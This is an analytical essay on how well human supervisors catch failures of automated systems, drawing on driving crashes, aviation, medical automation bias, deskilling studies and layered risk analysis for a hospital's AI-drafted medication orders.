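People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to the NTSB, which considers the research on this consistent. It cites work by Davies and Parasuraman showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures. As an invented example, suppose a machine fails dangerously 100 times a year and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, leaving ten accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to ten a year, but the supervisor, who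 now almost never sees one, misses half. Accidents fall to five a year, whereas the old miss rate would have predicted one. Any owner who improves a supervised machine has to consider that the supervisor may miss a larger share of its failures.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

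### Drivers who are told to keep watching

Many cars now have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver is responsible for watching the road. Some versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera tracks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people died, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

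These drivers were the only protection against hitting a stationary car, though they may not have known it. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges would cause false alarms. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to react under such conditions. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not mention the 65-mile-per-hour limit.

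In San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent the last five seconds looking back and forth between the central screen and the road. He looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he was watching the road for only about 33 of those metres. The camera system classified him as attentive because it gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a short glance at the road restarted the count.

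It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning may have brought his eyes back to the road, but he did not keep them there. Investigators estimate that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. A system built to that standard would probably have treated him as distracted, unless he had looked back at the road for that long.

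In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. She was impaired by alcohol, driving at 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone, and probably using a phone. When the NTSB had another person in the same model of car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. A camera can measure the direction of a driver's eyes, but a driver looking the right way may still be reading a message, or may be too drunk or absorbed in thought to react.

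These two drivers may have been unusually careless, and one was breaking the law in several ways, but the NTSB also cites research on ordinary driving. Reagan and colleagues found in 2021 and 2025 that drivers used in-car screens and portable devices more when partial automation was on than when they drove manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers also looked away from the road for longer at a time. These studies measured attention, so they don't show what share of dangerous errors drivers miss. But they make it hard to defend a safety argument that assumes drivers watch the road as closely with automation as without it.

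Supervisors also need a warning when the machine's sensors are impaired. In March 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to a more advanced stage after nine incidents in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. According to Transport Topics, the regulator is concerned that the system does not properly detect when its cameras' view has deteriorated or warn the driver. A driver can see fog or glare but cannot tell what a camera has stopped detecting. Electrek reports a separate federal investigation into 58 incidents that involved traffic violations such as running red lights. When a car is about to run a red light, the driver has to realise in time to brake that it is not going to stop. Neither investigation had established a defect at that point.

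### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Professional training does not remove the problem. The NTSB cites studies that found automation complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in simulated industrial monitoring. It also cites its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. Complacency tends to be lower when the task is simple. These findings don't include a miss rate for pilots.

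Pilots flying high above the ground usually have more time to react than drivers, but the extra time helps only if they can tell that something is wrong. On the Airbus A340, the warning computer ignored the fuel monitor, and on Flight 903 the displays went blank. Both crews depended on the machine for the information they needed to supervise it.

Understanding the problem can also take up most of the time available to respond. Bloomfield and Rushby place the loss of Air France 447 and the 737 MAX crashes among the accidents that arise when parts of a system interact in ways that nobody anticipated, sometimes after a single part has failed. Pilots are unlikely to have practised for such a situation. A reaction time measured in a simulator, where the crew recognises a familiar emergency, would then underestimate how long they need.

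### One operator for many vehicles

One operator can also supervise several driverless vehicles from a control room. How many the operator can manage depends on whether the vehicles send an alert when they need help or the operator has to spot the trouble.

Suppose each vehicle stops and asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes. An operator with ten vehicles is busy for 20 minutes in every hour, so about a third of requests have to wait. If ten operators share 100 vehicles, the ratio is still one to ten, but only about one request in 400 has to wait under the standard Erlang C queueing formula, because somebody is nearly always free. Readers can therefore infer little about response times from a published ratio of operators to vehicles unless the company also reports how it shares requests among operators.

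The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. If a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, all 100 vehicles may send a request at once, and 90 of them will have to wait. The owner has to show that a vehicle can wait safely and without blocking an ambulance.

Spotting trouble is far harder. An operator who looks at ten video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, leaves every vehicle unwatched for 18 seconds at a time. In Tempe, an attentive person would have had roughly two to four seconds to react. A request for help from the vehicle would not have saved the pedestrian either, because the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Remote operators can be very useful to a vehicle that has recognised its difficulty and stopped, but a safety argument should give them almost no credit for catching sudden errors that the vehicle has not detected. Gaube and colleagues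 warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Why a record of saves is not a miss rate

Supervisors do sometimes prevent accidents. In one incident before the Tempe crash, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test car, and the operator took control and steered away, hitting a parked car instead. Uber's records list this among 37 crashes and incidents, although the operator may well have prevented a much worse crash.

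In both Ford crashes, a driver ahead also avoided the stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet driver just ahead changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. An alert driver could therefore avoid these hazards, at least partly, but this isn't evidence of how well people supervise automation, because the report does not establish that either of these drivers' cars was driving itself.

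Companies that test automated cars can count how often their operators take over. At Uber, two icons appeared on a tablet for ten seconds after each takeover. The operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if the car had merely behaved oddly. This quick personal judgement could not establish what the car would have done without the takeover.

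Counting only takeovers and crashes can understate how often operators miss hazards, because some takeovers are unnecessary and some missed hazards end harmlessly. Suppose a company records 1,000 takeovers and one crash. It might claim that its operators miss only one hazard in 1,001. But if the car would have coped by itself in 960 of those takeovers, the operators stopped only 40 hazards. If they also missed nine hazards that ended harmlessly, perhaps because a pedestrian jumped back, they missed ten out of 50, or 20%.

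Takeovers can also become rarer because the operator has become complacent. If a car makes ten dangerous errors in a month and its operator stops nine, the log shows nine takeovers. If the operator stops only five of the next ten, the log shows five, and the car appears to have improved.

Crash reports do not reliably supply the missing number. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a message board post and of the other from an NTSB inquiry. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for about 85% of the partial-automation incidents that carmakers reported to the US regulator. Tesla's cars transmit much more crash data than Ford's, and investigators think that other makers' crashes are probably underreported. Misses that cause no harm usually go unreported.

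A company could recover some of this information by replaying its recordings in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the takeover. Uber ran such a simulation after the crash and found that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result depends on how well the simulator represents the car and the people around it. To find the harmless misses, the company would also have to search recordings of drives in which nobody took over.

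A more direct method is to create known hazards and count how many the supervisor stops. Uber did something similar when it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved like pedestrians. As with the pharmacist, supporting a claimed miss rate of 2% would take about 150 trials without a miss. The trials would also have to come without warning, late in a dull shift, because an operator on the seventy-third lap of a familiar route does not expect a hazard in the way a trainee on a test course does.

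## Why do people miss machine errors, and what helps?

A pharmacist may approve a wrong order because they trust the machine's draft, have stopped expecting errors, lack the records or time to check, or have lost the skill to see what is wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, retraining a pharmacist who only lacks time will cost the hospital money without catching more errors.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

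The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, such as watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Those people also get less practice, because the machine does the everyday work.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts show automation bias too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. In Qazi's 2025 trial, AI-trained physicians still did worse when given wrong advice. A promise to train reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they will miss few errors.

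*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives other medical examples. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another, wrong alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors. The article quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argue that a cue from a machine makes people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they already have.

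It is debatable whether people miss machine errors because of a flaw in human thinking. Checking takes effort, and a reviewer who accepts the output of a good machine is usually right. If people skip checks because they don't seem worth the effort, making checks easier or raising the stakes should help. Delaying the machine's answer should help more if people skip checks because they have already made up their minds after seeing it.

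### Deciding before the AI does

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the second idea in 2021 with what they called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these conditions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, so a hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the safest version.

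In a study by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and wrong AI outputs also had only a small effect on them. But the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

In the hospital, this remedy would require the pharmacist to work out each order before opening the draft, which is most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. It would take less time to read the patient's record first and note any reason to avoid a drug. This could catch penicillin for an allergic patient, though the hospital would have to test whether it does.

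### Explanations

Explanations, which owners often hope will make an AI's answers easier to check, can also make wrong answers more convincing. A test therefore has to measure how often people accept right and wrong outputs separately. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct drafts from 90% to 95% and of wrong drafts from 50% to 60%. If one draft in 20 is wrong, the reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 88% to about 92%, even though the reviewer misses more errors.

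A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

The difficulty of checking an AI's output may explain some of the mixed results. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. People also relied less on the AI when more money was at stake. These findings support the view that reviewers weigh effort against reward, at least in maze tasks.

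The pharmacist can check little in a paragraph about why the drug suits the diagnosis, and the model that wrote it also made the mistake. A link to the kidney test that determined the dose is more useful, because the pharmacist can open it and see whether the test exists.

### Rare errors

In experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

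Signal detection theory explains the demand for stronger evidence. Suppose that every order looks suspicious to some degree. Correct orders form a bell curve around 0, and wrong orders form one of the same width around a higher value, *d'*, which measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The reviewer sends back every order above a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of the orders is wrong, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

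*t* = *d'*/2 + (1/*d'*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Suppose a reviewer has a *d'* of 2.5 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If half the orders are wrong, a reviewer using the best threshold approves 1.5% of the wrong orders and sends back 37% of the correct ones. If one order in 100 is wrong, the best threshold shifts, and the reviewer approves 37% of the wrong orders and sends back 1.5% of the correct ones. The miss rate is about 25 times higher, although the reviewer is just as skilled and careful.

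Real readings of mammograms show a similar shift. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists, who did not know this proportion, gradually noticed how common cancer was.

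| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Reread with half cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reread with half cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists caught more cancers than the original screeners only because they recalled many more women. They were worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts: *d'*, calculated from the percentages, was about 1.3 for the reread without AI and 2.4 for the original screening. The lack of earlier images and patient histories probably explains some of the difference. The radiologists were also different people from the original screeners, and two of the three co-wrote the study, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

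With AI, *d'* rose to about 1.8, yet the radiologists missed more cancers. They caught 16 that they had previously missed but missed 39 that they had previously caught. They mostly dropped doubtful findings and kept the obvious ones. The AI's developers had not tuned it for a group in which half the women had cancer. Its threshold matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and using it seems to have moved the radiologists towards the same threshold, making them more reluctant to recall women.

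### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Rarity also affects how long it is worth checking. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a worker checks an AI's draft for *V* minutes. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes *κ* minutes on average, and the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially with time. A fraction *q* of drafts are wrong. Fixing an error costs *R* minutes, and missing one costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later. The expected cost of a draft is

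*V* + *qR*(1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)) + *qc* e^(−*V*/*κ*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *V* to zero gives the best checking time:

*q* e^(−*V*/*κ*) = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of all drafts that go out wrong. The right side does not contain *q*, so a better AI leaves this share unchanged until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, the worker checks less as the AI improves, which offsets the whole improvement. The table uses Lijo's example, in which *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600.

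| Drafts that are wrong | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that go out wrong | Worker's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 100% |

A hospital that measured its pharmacists' miss rate with an early version of the AI therefore could not use that figure for a better version. The exact result depends on the assumption that the search is exponential, and under other assumptions the share of drafts that go out wrong changes somewhat as the AI improves.

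This worker knows the AI's true error rate. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, but still finds some checking worthwhile, lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested such a false belief in an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. Because the reviewer was an AI, the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

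Telling reviewers the true error rate to curb excessive trust can discourage checking when errors are rare. A hospital pharmacist who is told that only one order in 2,000 is harmful may reasonably conclude that most checks are a waste of time. The hospital also has to explain what a missed error does to the patient, and allow time for checks that nearly always find nothing.

### Planted test errors

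Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and then tells the screener whether they caught it. The screener sees threats more often, and the airport learns how many its staff miss.

The hospital could plant 2,000 wrong orders a year among its 200,000 real ones. About one order in 100 would then be wrong, up from one in 2,000. If pharmacists missed 2% of the planted orders, the hospital would count about 40 misses, enough to place the true miss rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.7%.

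Lijo's formula suggests how much this could change the pharmacist's behaviour. Suppose the pharmacist checks just long enough to miss no more than one wrong order in every 5,000 orders. If one order in 2,000 is wrong, the pharmacist can miss 40% of the wrong orders and still meet that standard. With the planted errors, the same standard allows a miss rate of only about 2%. Reaching that rate means checking each order for more than four times as long, so planted errors cannot help much if the schedule does not allow the extra time. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist cannot recognise planted orders and cares as much about missing them as about missing real ones.

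Planting has other limits:

- It measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A pharmacist who catches every planted allergy may still miss an invented kidney test.
- As in the reader studies, crude errors make the miss rate look too low.
- The measured rate holds only while the planting continues, because wrong orders become rare again afterwards.
- More false alarms are likely. The radiologists who read mammograms with half cancers correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. In the hospital, each false alarm delays a patient's treatment.

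The hospital must also make sure that a planted order never reaches a patient, even when the pharmacist approves it.

### Evidence and time

Attention does not help if the reviewer has nothing to check the output against. A pharmacist who sees only an order cannot tell whether it is based on a real kidney test or an invented one, however long they look. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement. In such cases, the interface causes the low catch rate, and retraining the reviewer will not fix it.

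When the evidence is available, the exponential search model gives a rough estimate of the time a review needs. A reviewer who checks for as long as it takes on average to find an error catches 63% of errors. Catching 98% takes ln 50, or about 3.9, times as long. If a pharmacist needs one minute on average to find an error in an order, a 2% miss rate requires 3.9 minutes per order. For 200,000 orders a year, that is about 13,000 hours, or eight full-time pharmacists who do nothing else. Under these assumptions, the hospital's claim of a 2% miss rate is not credible if it employs only two.

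An interface that showed each fact in the draft beside its source could reduce this workload. If it cut the average search from a minute to 30 seconds, four pharmacists could achieve the same miss rate. In Lijo's model, easier checking lowers the share of drafts that go out with errors, whereas a more accurate AI mostly saves time. Vasconcelos's maze experiments support the idea that people check more when checking is easier.

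Readers in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study were also more likely to keep a finding when the evidence for it was clear. After seeing the AI's output, readers in one reading position dropped 29% of their suspicions about distorted tissue but only 8% of those about calcium deposits, which are easier to see.

A display of sources can't show what the draft left out, because an allergy the AI overlooked has no line in the draft to link from. Links may also draw the pharmacist's attention away from the rest of the record, much as readers in Alberdi's study missed more cancers when the program had left them unmarked. The hospital could reduce this risk by always showing the allergy list and current drugs, even when the draft doesn't mention them.

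Managers can undo all this by measuring only speed. Lijo compares two invented analysts who each receive a draft with two wrong figures. One spends 34 minutes checking and corrects both, and the other spends six minutes and corrects neither. A manager who measured only time would rate the second analyst as more productive. In the mammogram study, the average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. Anyone who looked only at reading time would see an improvement and overlook the missed cancers.

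### Colonoscopy without the AI

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

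The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

In the later period, the rate was 25.3% in examinations with AI, about three percentage points higher than in those without it. The same doctors had reached 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. When a trial compares only examinations done with and without AI after its introduction, some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from doctors performing worse without AI than they did before they had it.

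The before-and-after design allows other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The mix of patients also changed, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

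The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

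Even if the AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. If the cause is a habit of attention, the effect may fade quickly once the AI is gone.

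A later Norwegian trial is consistent with that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which did not differ clearly from their starting rate once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients.

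The two results do not necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall of up to about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in how doctors performed without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this study reassuring, but doctors may improve over such a long period anyway.

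The Polish situation is the closer comparison for a hospital whose second model fails one afternoon, because the pharmacist would have used the model that morning.

### A better checker and a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan's model shows how skill could decline even if managers do everything sensibly. An organisation uses people and an automated checker to find errors, and it pays for practice and training to keep the people skilled. The information from each source adds up:

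*d'*² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline here is what untrained people can detect. Reviewers who raise a false alarm on 5% of correct work detect a share Φ(*d'* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero.

The organisation then chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time. All the figures come from a simulation with values chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

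| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human skill that the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Information from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods into the failure | 77.8% | 71.5% |

Skill disappears because it adds so little to detection while the stronger checker is working. Starting from a skill of 0.48, one extra unit raises detection by about ten percentage points with the weaker checker but only 0.2 points with the stronger one. The same unit adds about 16 points if the stronger checker fails, but failures are too rare to make it worthwhile.

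The organisation with the stronger checker is still better off on average. Over a long history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the other organisation. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. That higher miss rate is acceptable to an owner who cares only about average losses, but not to one whose safety argument relies on people taking over when the checker fails.

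The result assumes that people's skill and the checker's information can replace each other. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expertise more valuable, in which case the effect may vanish. The model also covers only failures that staff recognise. If the checker stops catching errors without staff noticing, people will keep relying on it, so Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases.

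The organisation could instead require its staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. In the illustration, this adds about 15% to the cost with the stronger checker. It could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training. The hospital's pharmacist could send back more doubtful orders while the second model is down, if there are enough staff to deal with them.

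Training that starts after the failure comes too late for the first orders. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they must start with about 37% more skill than the job requires (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

Some industries already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules set an amount of practice, which is easier to measure than skill. But in 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, was not well placed to determine how often pilots did it. The hospital could have pharmacists review some orders each week without the AI's help, and could measure their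 skill by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

### A warning light from three other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a trial of a remedy that shows reviewers where to look. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. A control group saw the advice without being shown where to look.

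The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored this group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those. But the hospital can't convert it into a miss rate, because the score measures the quality of the reasoning, not the share of errors that physicians caught. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. I expect the traffic light to matter more, since a general benchmark figure is the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

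The physicians did better with help from three more models, so the remedy adds a diverse machine layer. It depends on those models not repeating the first model's mistake, but language models often make the same mistakes. When they all agree on a wrong answer, the light is green, which gives the physician one more reason to accept it.

The hospital's pharmacist is in this position. The 100 harmful orders that reach the pharmacist each year are the ones that the second model did not flag, so a light based on that model would be green for all of them. Lights based on other models might turn red for some. To find out how many, the hospital would have to give pharmacists these lights and test them on orders that the second model has already passed.

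## How should the layers be combined into one safety claim?

A regulator who reads the hospital's assurance case will want one number, the rate at which harmful orders reach patients. The rule for calculating it is short:

rate of harm = AI's error rate × guard's miss rate × second model's conditional miss rate × pharmacist's conditional miss rate

This calculation reverses the one that set the pharmacist's 2% limit. It gives the wrong result if it uses miss rates from separate tests of each layer instead of the conditional miss rates.

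Suppose the hospital buys a better AI, which drafts a harmful order once in 1,000 orders instead of once in 200. The hospital tests each layer separately on the same mixed collection of the AI's errors. The dose-limit program misses 10% of them, the second model 5% and the pharmacist 10%. Multiplying these rates gives

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million. At 200,000 orders a year, one harmful order would reach a patient every ten years. This is 20 times better than the hospital's limit of one in 100,000.

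The table follows 10,000 harmful drafts through the layers in order. Like the rates above, the figures are invented.

| Layer | Missed when tested on all 10,000 | Harmful drafts that reach it in use | Missed among those | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit program | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 500 (5%) | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Pharmacist | 1,000 (10%) | 300 | 165 | 0.55 |

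Of the 10,000 harmful drafts, 165 reach patients. The rate of harm is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.55, or about 1.7 in 100,000. This is 33 times the first answer and exceeds the hospital's limit.

Both calculations describe the same layers. The second model misses 500 of the 10,000 drafts, including 300 of the 1,000 that the dose-limit program passes. Much of its good score comes from spotting gross overdoses that the program would have blocked anyway.

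A hospital that has only the separate miss rates can still make a cautious claim. An error must get past every layer to cause harm, so the three layers together cannot miss more than the best one misses alone, which is 5%. The rate of harm is then at most 5 in 100,000, however strongly the failures are related. This limit holds only if each layer works as well in use as it did in its own test, and a pharmacist may check less carefully when a second model has already looked.

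### Testing on the errors that remain

The most direct way to find a conditional miss rate is to test the layers in order. The hospital cannot wait for natural errors, because only about six harmful orders a year get past both programs, and collecting 100 would take nearly 17 years.

The hospital could instead assemble about 3,300 harmful drafts, some from the AI's own record and the rest written for the test. Running them through the dose-limit program and the second model takes little effort. About 100 should get through, and the hospital can plant these among real orders. If the pharmacists miss 55 of them, their conditional miss rate is probably between 45% and 65%.

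Without such a test, analysts tend to borrow a figure from another industry. The nuclear and chemical industries both have established ways to estimate how much a human check reduces risk.

### Dependence in the nuclear industry

When one operator sets a valve wrongly, a second operator checking it may make the same mistake for the same reason. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* addresses this problem with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP starts with a basic error probability *N* for an action. If the preceding action failed, the analyst raises *N* according to one of five levels of dependence.

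| Dependence | Probability of error after an earlier failure | If *N* = 0.1 | If *N* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas are weighted averages of certain failure and the second action's basic failure rate. If the first action has failed, certain failure gets a weight of 1/20 under low dependence and 1/2 under high dependence. The pharmacist's 0.55 in the example is the high-dependence value for a basic rate of 0.1. The second model's 0.3 has to come from a test, because THERP deals with human actions.

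The last column shows that a checker's skill matters little when dependence is high. A tenfold improvement in *N* reduces the miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%. Even with low dependence, the miss rate stays above 5%, so no pharmacist could reach the 2% that the hospital's original calculation required.

Analysts choose the level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The percentages behind the levels are also a matter of judgement. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that the levels cover the range of possible dependence unevenly. For *N* = 0.1,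 no level gives a probability between 0.23 and 0.55.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. In their eight example pairs of actions, the estimated chance that one failure leads to the next ranges from 20% to 100%, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's three middle levels of dependence. These estimates are very rough, since each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. Dependence was higher when the two actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are really one task. An analyst might well have assumed that dependence would be lower when a pharmacist checks a machine's draft, because checking and drafting call for different kinds of thinking.

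None of this validates the formulas for review of AI. They were made for one human action following another, and even there the evidence for them is thin. A hospital would need its own data to justify a level of dependence, and with those data it could calculate the miss rate directly. The formulas are still useful for challenging an optimistic claim. If a supplier says that reviewers miss 10% of errors, the hospital can ask whether the safety claim would still hold if they missed 55%.

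### When a chemical plant may count on its operator

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of each independent layer. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these layers. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives the usual pfd for this layer as 0.1, provided the alarm shares no hardware with whatever caused the problem. But *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow a hundredfold reduction in risk.

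The conditions for credit are more useful to the hospital than the figure. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, a consultancy's paper, requires every layer to be

- independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers;
- capable of stopping the accident, which includes being fast enough;
- maintained, or kept in practice;
- validated, with evidence that it achieves the claimed pfd.

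The owner must also document all this and audit it regularly. If a layer relies on a person, Process Improvement Institute (2011) adds that the person must have enough time to act and be physically able to do so. It also warns that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds.

Process Improvement Institute (2026) shows how strict the first condition is. In its example, an operator draws liquid from a storage tank and must switch to another before the level gets too low. The ordinary level gauge and its alarm get no credit, because the accident starts when the operator fails to act on that gauge. A separate set of sensors with its own alarm gets credit, and it leaves the operator more than 60 minutes to switch tanks.

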